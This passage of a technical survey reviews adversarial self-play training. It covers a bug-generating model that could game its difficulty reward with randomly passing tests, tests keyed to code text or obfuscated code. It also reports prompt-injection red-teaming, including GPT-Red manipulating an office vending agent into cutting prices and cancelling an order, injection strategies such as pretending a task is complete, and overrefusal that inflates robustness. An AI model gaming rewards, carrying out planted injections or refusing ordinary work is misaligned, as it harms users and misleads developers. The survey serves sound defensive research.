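In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is built into the method. In their system, one model both introduces bugs into real software and repairs them. To propose a bug, it submits the faulty code with tests that define the correct behaviour. The system confirms that the tests pass on the original code and that some fail on the faulty version. It also restores each changed file separately, and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing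 test pass.

The model then makes eight attempts at a repair. With *s* as the share that succeed, the reward for the bug is

- −1 if it fails the checks,
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the expected reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

The last term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. The expression is highest when *p* is about 0.26, close to the roughly 0.2 that Wei and colleagues read from their graph. The generator therefore does best by keeping the success rate at this level permanently, and it gains nothing if the target model improves.

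In games such as Go and chess, long self-play can lead to superhuman skill because each side does better only by playing better. Here, however, a sufficiently capable generator could maximize its reward in ways that teach the target model nothing.

The generator could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time, so the reward would not depend on whether the repair was correct. Requiring tests to give the same result every time would not prevent this, because a test could base its result on a number computed from the text of the submitted code. The result would be unpredictable but identical on every run. The test could also recognise the original code and always let it pass. If the generator could not change the tests, it could hide a random fault in the program and make the rest of the code unreadable.

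Wei and colleagues call another strategy "tunnel vision", in which the generator finds a single way to adjust difficulty. It might set multiplication problems and lengthen the numbers whenever the target model improves. It could also join several moderately hard tasks and require all of them to be correct. If the model solves each of four tasks 70% of the time, it would solve all four 24% of the time. Every label would be right, but the model would practise only a narrow set of skills.

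Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical possibilities. They don't show that current models will find them, and they note that a generator without information about how its training works might never do so. Their system improved throughout its 150 training steps, raising the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The "or" theorems are the closest observed case of tunnel vision, and they appeared only in a much longer run. In VHG, the average size of a valid integral problem also grew, from 24 symbols and operations in the first round to 44 in the third, while scores were still rising. Growing complexity alone therefore does not show that a generator has stopped being useful.

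### Limiting what the generator can exploit

Wei and colleagues propose three precautions. The generator should draw on large, varied collections of real material, such as existing software. It should stay close to its original instructions, and training should end before it settles into a narrow strategy. Finally, developers who use self-play to improve a model's ordinary language should also keep training it on human writing, because two models can otherwise develop an efficient way of communicating that people do not understand.

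Their experiments support using real material. When they simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Removing whole sections of code produced better training problems, and combining this with reversing past changes from the software's history worked best.

They also tried rewarding the generator only for passing the checks, regardless of how often the repairs succeeded. Removing the reward for difficulty takes away the incentive for the strategies they describe, and in this system the results were almost as good.

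Bailey and colleagues found that a frozen generator gave worse final results than a trained one, even one trained without the Guide. The target model soon learned to prove most of the theorems the frozen generator could produce, leaving fewer useful ones. The two findings are compatible because Wei and colleagues use the same model for both roles. Their generator kept changing as the model learned to repair bugs, even without a reward for difficulty, whereas Bailey and colleagues' generator was a separate model.

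Other developers keep the exact checker but change the generator's reward for a valid problem. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) multiplies scores for validity, correctness and structure. The structure score is based on problems that are moderately difficult for the current target model, and this reward worked better than one based on the success rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses Python and Lean as checkers and bases the generator's reward on the direction in which a problem moves the target model, instead of on difficulty alone. Bailey and colleagues expect the Guide will also need to learn during training, since the problems that help a model will change as it improves.

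## Prompt-injection training: confirmed attacks that repeat one another

AI agents read emails, web pages and files while they work, and some of that text was written by strangers. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in such text to make the agent do something its user did not ask for, such as forwarding a private file. To make agents resistant, developers generate injections, keep those that work, and retrain the agent on them. They do this in a sandbox, a simulated environment with invented accounts and data, where a program can check what the agent did. The labels should therefore be more reliable than in loops where someone has to judge a text. However, thousands of successful attacks may all use the same trick.

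A prompt injection can be direct, where the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, or indirect, where the injection is hidden in material the agent reads. A content filter can block a harmful request outright, but an agent cannot deal with an indirect injection by refusing the task, because the user's request is harmless and the text carrying the injection often contains information the agent needs.

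*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the record of each run to see whether the agent carried out the injected task and whether it completed the user's task. An agent can do both, one or neither. The correct response to every injection is to ignore it and finish the user's task, so nobody has to write a separate label for each example.

### GPT-Red: an attacker trained against many defenders

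In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a language model that specialises in writing injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how it trained alongside a group of defender models:

1. The system picks a task for an agent, a defender model to carry it out, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email. The attacker can change only that place.
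3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The system scores both models and updates them by reinforcement learning.

The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. These rewards are usually not exact opposites, because the defender can resist the attack and still fail the task.

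Step 4 has the same purpose as the validity check in VHG. Without it, the attacker could win by altering parts of the run that no outsider could reach. When the attacker replaces an image the defender needs, the new image must preserve the facts required to answer the user. Otherwise, the defender would fail the task even if it made no mistake.

Some labels are still wrong. In one direct injection, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese characters as banned symbols, so it marked an ordinary reply as a failure. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as a common trick of their attackers. A defender trained on many cases like this one might learn to avoid Chinese.

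### What OpenAI reported

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and training it took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier contest, compared with 13% for people. Part of this lead probably comes from being able to test drafts, because GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it and did much better when it could try drafts on the defender.

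GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against the finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In harder tests with indirect injections, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all coding tasks from training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks.

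When the researchers replayed the contest's human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a person found to be a grading error. This is an extreme case of wrong labels making up a larger share of recorded failures as real failures become rarer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tests contain label noise, ambiguity or errors in the reward, but do not estimate how much. One grading error in every 2,000 attempts would be enough to account for the entire 0.05% failure rate.

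A model that refused more requests would also look more robust. OpenAI states that it tested for excessive refusals and found normal capabilities unaffected, but gives no figures. It has not disclosed how many of GPT-Red's attacks went into GPT-5.6's training or how often the validity checks made mistakes. In the paper, OpenAI says only that the researchers inspected the checks and found them highly effective. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers cannot use it.

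Comparing GPT-5.6 with older models does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because the models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model provides better evidence. The model became more robust when its attacker also learned during training than when the attacker stayed fixed, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts.

The attacker needed varied opponents because, in early experiments with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders that had different weaknesses, it had to look for the weakness of each one. After a run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that had beaten one did not always work on the others.

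### More attacks, weaker defence

Attackers trained to jailbreak chatbots also produce less varied attacks as they learn. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods found either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The variety of attacks for each harmful request fell to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's, while the success rate kept rising.

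He et al. tested how this affects the defence. They ran two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 simulated tasks. Both use group-relative scoring and reward each attack that hijacks the agent, which means getting it to carry out the injected task. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282.

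The researchers then retrained the model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to take the same actions on an attacked task that it had taken on the clean version. They repeated everything with Llama-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

The researchers tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that were not in the training data. One consisted of prewritten text. The other two were searches that rewrote an injection up to about 250 times per task. The table gives the share of tasks hijacked by whichever attack worked best. Its last column shows the results for PIPETTE, the researchers' own generator.

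| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But as Zorz points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the widest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps are only one or two tasks, and one favours PISmith. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the hijacking rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks. The results are good evidence that collecting more attacks need not improve the defence,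 but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

### Why different wording can hide the same strategy

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from using a few strategies on more tasks. Each strategy draws the agent away from the user's task, for example by pretending that the task is already complete or by disguising the injected task as an ordinary item in the agent's workflow. Once a strategy works, the generator can earn a high reward by using it everywhere, and retraining on thousands of versions of it may fix only one weakness.

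Both generators try to prevent repeated attacks, but their methods respond to wording. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choice, and reduces this reward once its attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer tried rewarding attacks that shared few phrases with one another, or that were far apart when a model converted them into lists of numbers. Its generator earned these rewards by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy. Attacks that differ only in their targets also look different because they contain different names, addresses and account numbers.

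*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a similar problem with jailbreaks. Encouraging less predictable word choice improved variety only slightly, and the paper concludes that the reward probably needs to measure strategy instead.

### Rewarding a new strategy

PIPETTE measures strategies by building a dictionary of them. A small language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out the details of the task. Another model converts each explanation into a list of numbers, *x*. The system then looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to approximate all the explanations:

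minimise ½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁

The columns of *X* are the explanations, and the columns of *D* are the basic strategies. *Γ* records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many strategies at once, with *α* setting the strength of the second penalty.

For a new attack, the system finds the closest combination of known strategies and shows the most important ones to a language model. This grader rates how completely they explain the attack. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score, and the generator's extra reward is

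coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, so the generator cannot earn the reward by writing strange but useless text.

Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed. They all get the same success reward, so scoring that reward relative to the group gives the generator no training signal. If the known strategies fully explain five of the attacks but only a quarter of the sixth, the coverage rewards are 0 for the five and 0.75 for the sixth. The system scores each kind of reward separately before combining them, so the sixth attack gets a coverage advantage of +2.24 and the others get −0.45 each.

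PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, keeping earlier explanations and adding those of new attacks that score below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the generator could find one new strategy and collect the extra reward for it indefinitely. With a dictionary of only recent attacks, it could return to old strategies once they had dropped out.

PIPETTE's generator collected 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than RL-Hammer's or PISmith's, and its collection gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons. By the end, its dictionary also explained unseen attacks better, averaging about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two rebuilds.

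These results support the idea that variety matters, but the generators also sampled tasks differently. At each step, PIPETTE generated six attacks for each of 12 tasks, while RL-Hammer generated 32 and PISmith 16 for each of four tasks. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE would have attempted each task about five times and the others about twice. This difference could have made PIPETTE's attacks more varied even without the new reward. He and colleagues also did not compare their grader's ratings with human judgements, and they do not claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

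*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also supports the link. It added RL-Hammer's attacks to a collection of fixed ones. The retrained agent was better at resisting attacks like those in its training data, but no more robust to strategies it had not seen.

### Agents that give up the user's task

If developers rewarded an agent only for resisting injections, it could earn full marks by stopping whenever it read anything suspicious. The reward that He and colleagues used for ordinary reinforcement learning requires more:

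reward = (user's task completed) × (1 − injected task carried out)

Each term is 0 or 1. An agent earns 0 whether it abandons the user's task or obeys the injection, although the two failures need opposite corrections. The single score also applies to every step of the run. When an agent reads a document correctly, begins the right task and then obeys an injection, training discourages the correct steps along with the bad one. The agent may learn to avoid outside material altogether.

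The retrained agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. Before retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of 97 injection-free tasks, and Llama-8B completed 40.2%. After retraining, the rates were as follows.

| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
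| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Fine-tuning gave lower hijacking rates than reinforcement learning, but the agents also got less done. The gap in hijacking rates between the two existing generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, was widest when Qwen3-4B was trained with reinforcement learning. The model was harder to hijack after training on RL-Hammer's attacks than on PISmith's, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks, which may explain some of its resistance.

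PIPETTE's second stage addresses this in two ways. First, the agent learns to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It may use facts from outside text for the user's task but must not take on new tasks from that text. A language model judges whether the agent's reasoning includes both checks.

Second, each token in the agent's output gets its own score. The developer planted the injection and so knows exactly which text it is. After the agent acts, the system calculates how likely it would have been to write the same token under two added instructions, one to ignore the injection and one to follow it:

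token score = log [ probability if told to ignore it / probability if told to follow it ]

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.1 under the second, its score is log 6, or about 1.8. Training then makes the token more likely, by an amount that also depends on the result of the whole run. Tokens that fit the injected task get negative scores. The scores therefore separate useful steps from harmful ones, even within the same failed run.

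With both changes, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of the ordinary tasks and Llama-8B 41.2%, slightly more than before any retraining. Qwen3-4B gained only three tasks over the original. It completed 60.8% when the questions were added without the token scores, so the token scores account for four more tasks.

The full method also worked on larger models. Under the stronger of the two searches, the share of tasks hijacked fell from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 90% of these tests, down from 97.5%. The search used a small, four-billion-parameter model to write its attacks, and a stronger model might succeed more often.

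PIPETTE makes only one pass, unlike GPT-Red's training. Its generator attacks the original agent throughout, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after retraining. A second pass might be hard to start, because the generator would rarely succeed against the retrained agent and so would have little to learn from.

### Comparing two answers when success is hard to score

A sandbox can show whether an agent sent a file, but no program can reliably decide how harmful a written answer is. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first published in December 2025, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) address this problem for jailbreaks. Their system, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender together and has a language model choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. They argue that language models compare answers more reliably than they score them, and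 that a model in training can learn to exploit badly calibrated scores.

The attacker rewrites a request without changing its intent. The defender should respond to harmful requests with safe, related information and help with harmless ones. The attacker tries to make it comply with harmful requests and withhold help on harmless ones. Paulus and colleagues did not reward the attacker every time the defender did badly, because the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish.

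A separate check identifies rewrites that change the request's meaning. These always rank below faithful rewrites, and the judge rates the defender's answers to them equally, so the defender doesn't learn to answer the wrong request.

From each comparison, training lowers the loss

−log *σ*( *β* log [*π*(better)/*π*₀(better)] − *β* log [*π*(worse)/*π*₀(worse)] )

Here *π* is the probability that the current model gives an answer, *π*₀ is the original model's probability, and *σ* turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant *β* limits how far the model moves from the original. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

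After training with a judge that compared answers in pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the jailbreaks in HarmBench, a standard test, down from 31.6% before training. With a judge that scored each answer separately, the rate was 14.1%. On a second test, WildJailbreak, the rates were 8.5% with comparisons and 30.8% with separate scores. Rewards during training looked better with separate scores, which would be expected if the models had learned to exploit the judge. But the two runs used different judges, so their rewards are not directly comparable.

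AdvGame normally generates its training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model. Removing the averaging had an even larger effect, raising the harmful-answer rates to 19.9% and 49.5%.

Rewarding the attacker for causing refusals did not stop the models from refusing harmless requests. On harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones, the rate of helpful answers fell from 100% to 94.4% for the Qwen model and from 98.8% to 69.9% for a Llama model.

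## Replay queues: choosing which weak point to train on next

A training loop that stores its generated examples soon has more than it can train on, so it needs a rule for choosing the next ones. The obvious rule, training on whatever the model fails most often, puts mislabelled examples at the front of the queue. Research on better rules began with computer games, where the stored examples are levels and the game computes the score, so there are no labels to get wrong. A level can still be impossible, though, which makes it resemble a mislabelled problem because the agent fails every time.

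### Prioritized Level Replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) trains an agent on games with computer-generated levels. It stores each level the agent has played, with a score for how much the agent might still learn from it. Before each game, it picks either a new level or a stored one. The agent plays a stored level again rather than learning from recordings of its earlier attempts.

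The score measures how far the agent's expectations were from the outcome. At every step, the agent estimates the reward it will still collect, *V*. The error at step *t* is

*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

where *r*ₜ is the reward received, *s*ₜ is the state of the game, and *γ* discounts later rewards. The level's score averages the size of the accumulated errors over all *T* steps:

*S* = (1/*T*) Σₜ | Σₖ≥ₜ (*γλ*)ᵏ⁻ᵗ *δ*ₖ |

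The constant *λ* sets how much the errors at later steps count. A level scores high if the agent did much better or much worse than it predicted.

The system then ranks the levels, with the highest score first, and uses only the ranks:

*P*_S(level *i*) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/*β*) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/*β*)

A small *β* concentrates replay on the top of the list. But each score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, so scores go out of date as the agent improves. A second distribution therefore favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time:

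*P*_C(level *i*) = (*c* − *C*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (*c* − *C*ⱼ)

Here *c* is the number of games played so far, and *C*ᵢ is the value of *c* when the agent last played level *i*. The final probability is (1 − *ρ*)*P*_S + *ρP*_C.

Suppose the queue holds three levels, listed from highest score to lowest, which the agent last played 10, 30 and 60 games ago. With *β* and *ρ* both at 0.1, the values Jiang and colleagues chose for Procgen, a set of 16 games, the replay probabilities are 91%, 3% and 6%. The lowest-scoring level is replayed twice as often as the middle one only because its score is older.

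Such a concentrated queue works only because replaying a level changes its score. Once the agent masters the top level, it makes smaller errors there and another level ranks first. An example whose score never fell would receive about nine in ten replays indefinitely.

After training on 200 levels of each game, agents with this queue scored 28% higher on unseen levels than agents that picked levels at random, with statistically significant improvements in 10 of the 16 games. Jiang and colleagues found gains only when the queue used both scores and staleness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this two-part formula.

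### Why large errors can mislead

Jiang and colleagues expected levels far beyond the agent's ability to get low scores. An agent that always fails a level should learn to expect failure there, so its prediction errors become small. On levels at the limit of its ability, results vary, so the errors stay large.

This argument assumes that the agent can identify which kind of level it is playing. If it sees only part of a maze, an impossible maze may look like an ordinary one. The agent then keeps predicting success, and each failure produces a large error that keeps the level's score high. A level with random rewards would also keep a high score, because training cannot make its outcome predictable.

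*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) ranked levels in the queue by a different measure, regret, which is the gap between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own. Regret is zero on an impossible level because no agent could do better. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible result, so practical systems estimate regret from the agent's errors or from its best result so far.

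Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two such estimates on a simulated robot that navigates with a distance sensor. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. One estimate was unrelated to whether the robot solved a level only some of the time, and rose slightly with its success rate. The other was weakly related to this, but varied so much that it ranked many mastered levels alongside useful ones. These queues therefore wasted effort mostly on levels the robot had already mastered, rather than impossible ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's expectations were inaccurate because it saw so little of its surroundings.

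One proposed score for a level is its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on that level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a single attempt's outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Learnability is highest at *p* = ½ and zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds.

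Rutherford and colleagues' system avoids old scores by rebuilding the queue. By default, it tests the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and starts again after 50 training updates. Half of each training batch comes from the queue and half is new. They compared methods on the solvable levels where each trained agent did worst, and their method did best in all four of their test environments. The methods were about equal on the robot's average success over all levels.

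Another experiment ranked levels by failure rate, 1 − *p*. This worked as well as *p*(1 − *p*) when every level was known to be solvable, but poorly otherwise, because impossible levels ranked highest. VHG also rewards failure, so it needs its checker to keep impossible problems from being rewarded.

### Three problems with eight attempts each

The same scores can order a queue of mathematics problems, where *p* is the share of attempts that match the stored answer. Suppose the queue contains three:

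- a hard problem with a correct key, which the model solves once in eight attempts;
- a problem with a misprinted key, which none of the eight attempts matches;
- the problem of counting an octagon's diagonals, with 40 stored as the answer instead of 20. The model makes the same mistake and answers 40 five times.

| Problem | Success rate *p* | Failure rate 1 − *p* | Learnability *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
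| Hard, correct key | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| Misprinted key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Octagon, wrong key | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.234 |

Ranking problems by failure puts the misprinted one first. With the Procgen settings, that problem would take up about 90% of the replays, and its score would never fall. Ranking by learnability drops the misprinted problem but places the octagon problem above the hard one.

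With group-relative scoring, the octagon problem is the worse mistake. The misprint only wastes computation, while the octagon problem strengthens the model's error, because each answer of 40 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct answer gets −1.29. Learnability is the variance of the rewards within the group, so problems that cause large updates score highly whether or not the key is right. Training on the octagon problem pushes *p* towards 1, which lowers its score until it leaves the queue, but by then the model has learned the wrong answer.

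Eight attempts is also a small sample. A model that solves a problem one time in eight on average will fail all eight attempts 34% of the time. A queue that permanently deletes problems with no matches would therefore lose about a third of such problems on the first test.

### Queues of generated problems

Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, adapted Prioritized Level Replay to language models. Their queue stores settings for a program that generates problems, such as the number of dice in a probability question. Each setting can produce any number of problems, and a program also marks the answers. A problem solved in *s* of *n* attempts scores 1 − *s*/*n*, or 0 if it was never solved. A setting's priority is the average score of its recent problems plus a bonus that grows with the time since its last use.

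For the three problems above, this score would be 0.875, 0 and 0.375, so the hard problem comes first. But if the model matched a wrong key once in eight attempts, that problem would also score 0.875. Faro and colleagues' version of group-relative scoring would reinforce the mistake further, because it divides by the mean absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. The one matching attempt would get an advantage of +4.00 instead of the standard +2.65. The method therefore depends on reliable keys, which its problem generators are designed to supply.

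The queue also grows. The system replaces some of the chosen settings with random ones. It changes others slightly, mostly those on which the model has mixed results. The table shows the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model on dice problems after 500 training steps.

| Queue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed settings, chosen at random | 31.9% |
| Fixed settings, chosen by priority | 31.2% |
| Priority, with random new settings | 33.5% |
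| Random choice, with altered settings | 47.1% |
| Priority, with altered settings | 62.5% |
| Priority, with both | 71.8% |

Priority did not help on the fixed collection, which soon held little that the model could learn from. It helped when the queue could create variants of the settings it ranked highly. The 47.1% version also altered settings regardless of their difficulty, so the 15-point gap is not due to priority alone. On a task about finding islands in a grid, priority did help with a fixed queue, raising accuracy from 45.3% to 52.0%, although the results varied considerably between runs.

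*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* stores individual problems instead. Each problem is a short story about a decision, such as how many of each of two products a factory should make, paired with a mathematical formulation that optimisation software solves to obtain the stored answer. The target model receives only the story and attempts the problem eight times. The system counts how many attempts match the stored answer, discards problems with zero or eight matches, and classes the rest as hard (one or two), medium (three to six) or easy (seven).

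In each round, 80% of the training problems are new and 20% come from a store of up to 512. Within both groups, the system draws hard, medium and easy problems with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These weights would favour the hard problem with one match over the octagon problem with five. When the store is full, the system removes easy problems first. It also limits the number of problems with the same structure to keep the store varied.

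After each round, the system uses the training attempts to update the difficulty classes of the stored problems it just replayed. Only about 13 of the 64 training problems in each round are stored problems. The queue has no staleness term, so a problem can keep an outdated class for many rounds.

Removing the store lowered average accuracy on six tests from 81.6% to 72.9%. Replay cannot account for the whole drop, because the store also supplies the example problems in the generator's instructions. Favouring hard problems worked better than favouring medium or easy ones, most clearly on the harder tests.

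The filter discards most of what the generator produces. Over 15 rounds, the target model failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems whose formulations the software had solved. Some of these problems were presumably too hard, but others may have had stored answers that didn't match their stories. The generator's instructions require the story to include every number in the formulation, but the automatic checks cover only the formulation and the code, so they would miss a story that leaves out a limit. The stored answer would then be correct for the formulation but wrong for the problem the target model reads. The paper does not report how often this happened.

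### Subtracting the loss of a held-out model

To tell hard examples from mislabelled ones, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use a second model that has never trained on the example. Their method, RHO-LOSS, gives each example the score

score = loss of the target model − loss of the held-out model

The loss is −log of the probability that a model gives to the stored label. The method works as follows:

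1. Train a small model on data set aside for this purpose.
2. Record its loss on every example in the main training set.
3. At each training step, draw a large random batch and compute the target model's current loss on it.
4. Train only on the examples with the largest difference between the two losses.

The held-out model's loss estimates how well a model can predict the label from other data. Suppose an image of a shirt is accidentally labelled "dress". Both models have a high loss on it because they can't predict that label from other images. A hard but correctly labelled image has a high loss only for the target model, provided the held-out model can predict its label from other data. In this example, ranking by the target model's loss alone would put the mislabelled image first.

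| Image | Target model's probability for the label | Held-out model's probability | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, correct label | 10% | 60% | 2.30 − 0.51 | 1.79 |
| Wrong label | 2% | 2% | 3.91 − 3.91 | 0 |
| Already learned | 98% | 60% | 0.02 − 0.51 | −0.49 |

The target model's loss, which is one part of the score, is always current. Mindermann and colleagues compute the held-out loss only once, which saves work and did not reduce accuracy on any dataset they tested.

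In tests with deliberately added wrong labels, ranking examples by loss or by the size of the resulting update selected mostly the mislabeled ones. On Clothing-1M, a million shop photographs with unreliable labels, RHO-LOSS matched the accuracy of random selection in one eighteenth of the training steps and finished 2% higher. Its held-out model, trained on a tenth of the data, was only 62% accurate. That was good enough because only the differences between the model's losses on different examples affect the ranking.

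This approach could also catch the octagon problem. The target model gives the stored answer, 40, with probability 5/8, so its loss is 0.47. If the held-out model gives 40 only a tenth of the time, its loss is 2.30 and the score is −1.83. But if the held-out model makes the same mistake more often than the target model, the score is positive and the problem stays in the queue. Systematic label errors have the same effect. If shops regularly file one kind of jacket under "coat", the held-out model learns this from its own share of the data, and the wrong labels look learnable.

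The method also gives low scores to correctly labelled examples that are unlike most of the data, because the held-out model cannot predict them either. Mindermann and colleagues intend this, since such examples matter less for average performance. But developers who generate attacks on a filter or an agent may want to train on those examples.

Choosing examples also takes computation. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that scoring a batch ten times as large as the training batch would take about 3.3 times the computation of the training step. Extra machines can do this work in parallel, but *No Train No Gain* (2023), a comparison of efficient training methods, counts it against the training budget in its main results because not every developer has spare machines. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the same subtraction to reinforcement learning.

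### Keeping the input and dropping the label

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses training losses to estimate which labels are correct, without setting data aside. A network tends to fit correct labels before it memorises wrong ones, so examples with wrong labels have higher losses early in training. After a short warm-up on all the data, the method fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses. For each example, it then calculates *w*, the probability that the loss belongs to the curve with the lower mean.

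Examples with *w* of at least 0.5 keep their labels, in adjusted form:

new label = *w* × (stored label) + (1 − *w*) × (network's prediction)

Suppose *w* is 0.7, the stored label is "cat", and the network predicts 40% cat and 60% dog. The new label is 82% cat and 18% dog, which a further step sharpens to 95% cat and 5% dog.

For the other examples, the method discards the label but keeps the image. It trains two networks, averages their predictions over several altered copies of the image, and uses the result as the label. Each network also divides the data for the other. If a network divided its own data, a wrong label it had started to memorise would have a low loss and pass as correct.

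The division fails when labelling mistakes follow a pattern, such as deer labelled as horses, because the network learns the pattern during the warm-up and nearly all the losses fall close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore penalise confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out.

In an adversarial loop, this method, like other kinds of relabelling, would remove the correct labels from many hard examples. The octagon problem has a low loss, so it would keep its wrong answer. Treating suspect examples as unlabelled is safer in a whole dataset than in a queue that already consists of failures.

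### Disagreement in rank across models

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, use three small networks to distinguish uncertain examples from mislabelled ones. They train each network briefly, then rank all the training images by that network's loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. An image with a wrong label should rank near 1 for every network. A correctly labelled image near the boundary between two classes may be easy for one network and hard for another.

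They compute two scores from these ranks. Rank variance is the variance of an image's rank across the networks. Total rank variance is *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average rank, which is the learnability formula with the average rank in place of the success rate. Four invented images show how the scores differ.

| Image | Ranks | Rank variance | Total rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a boundary, correct label | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
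| Wrong label | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Wrong label that one network fits | 0.35, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.19 |
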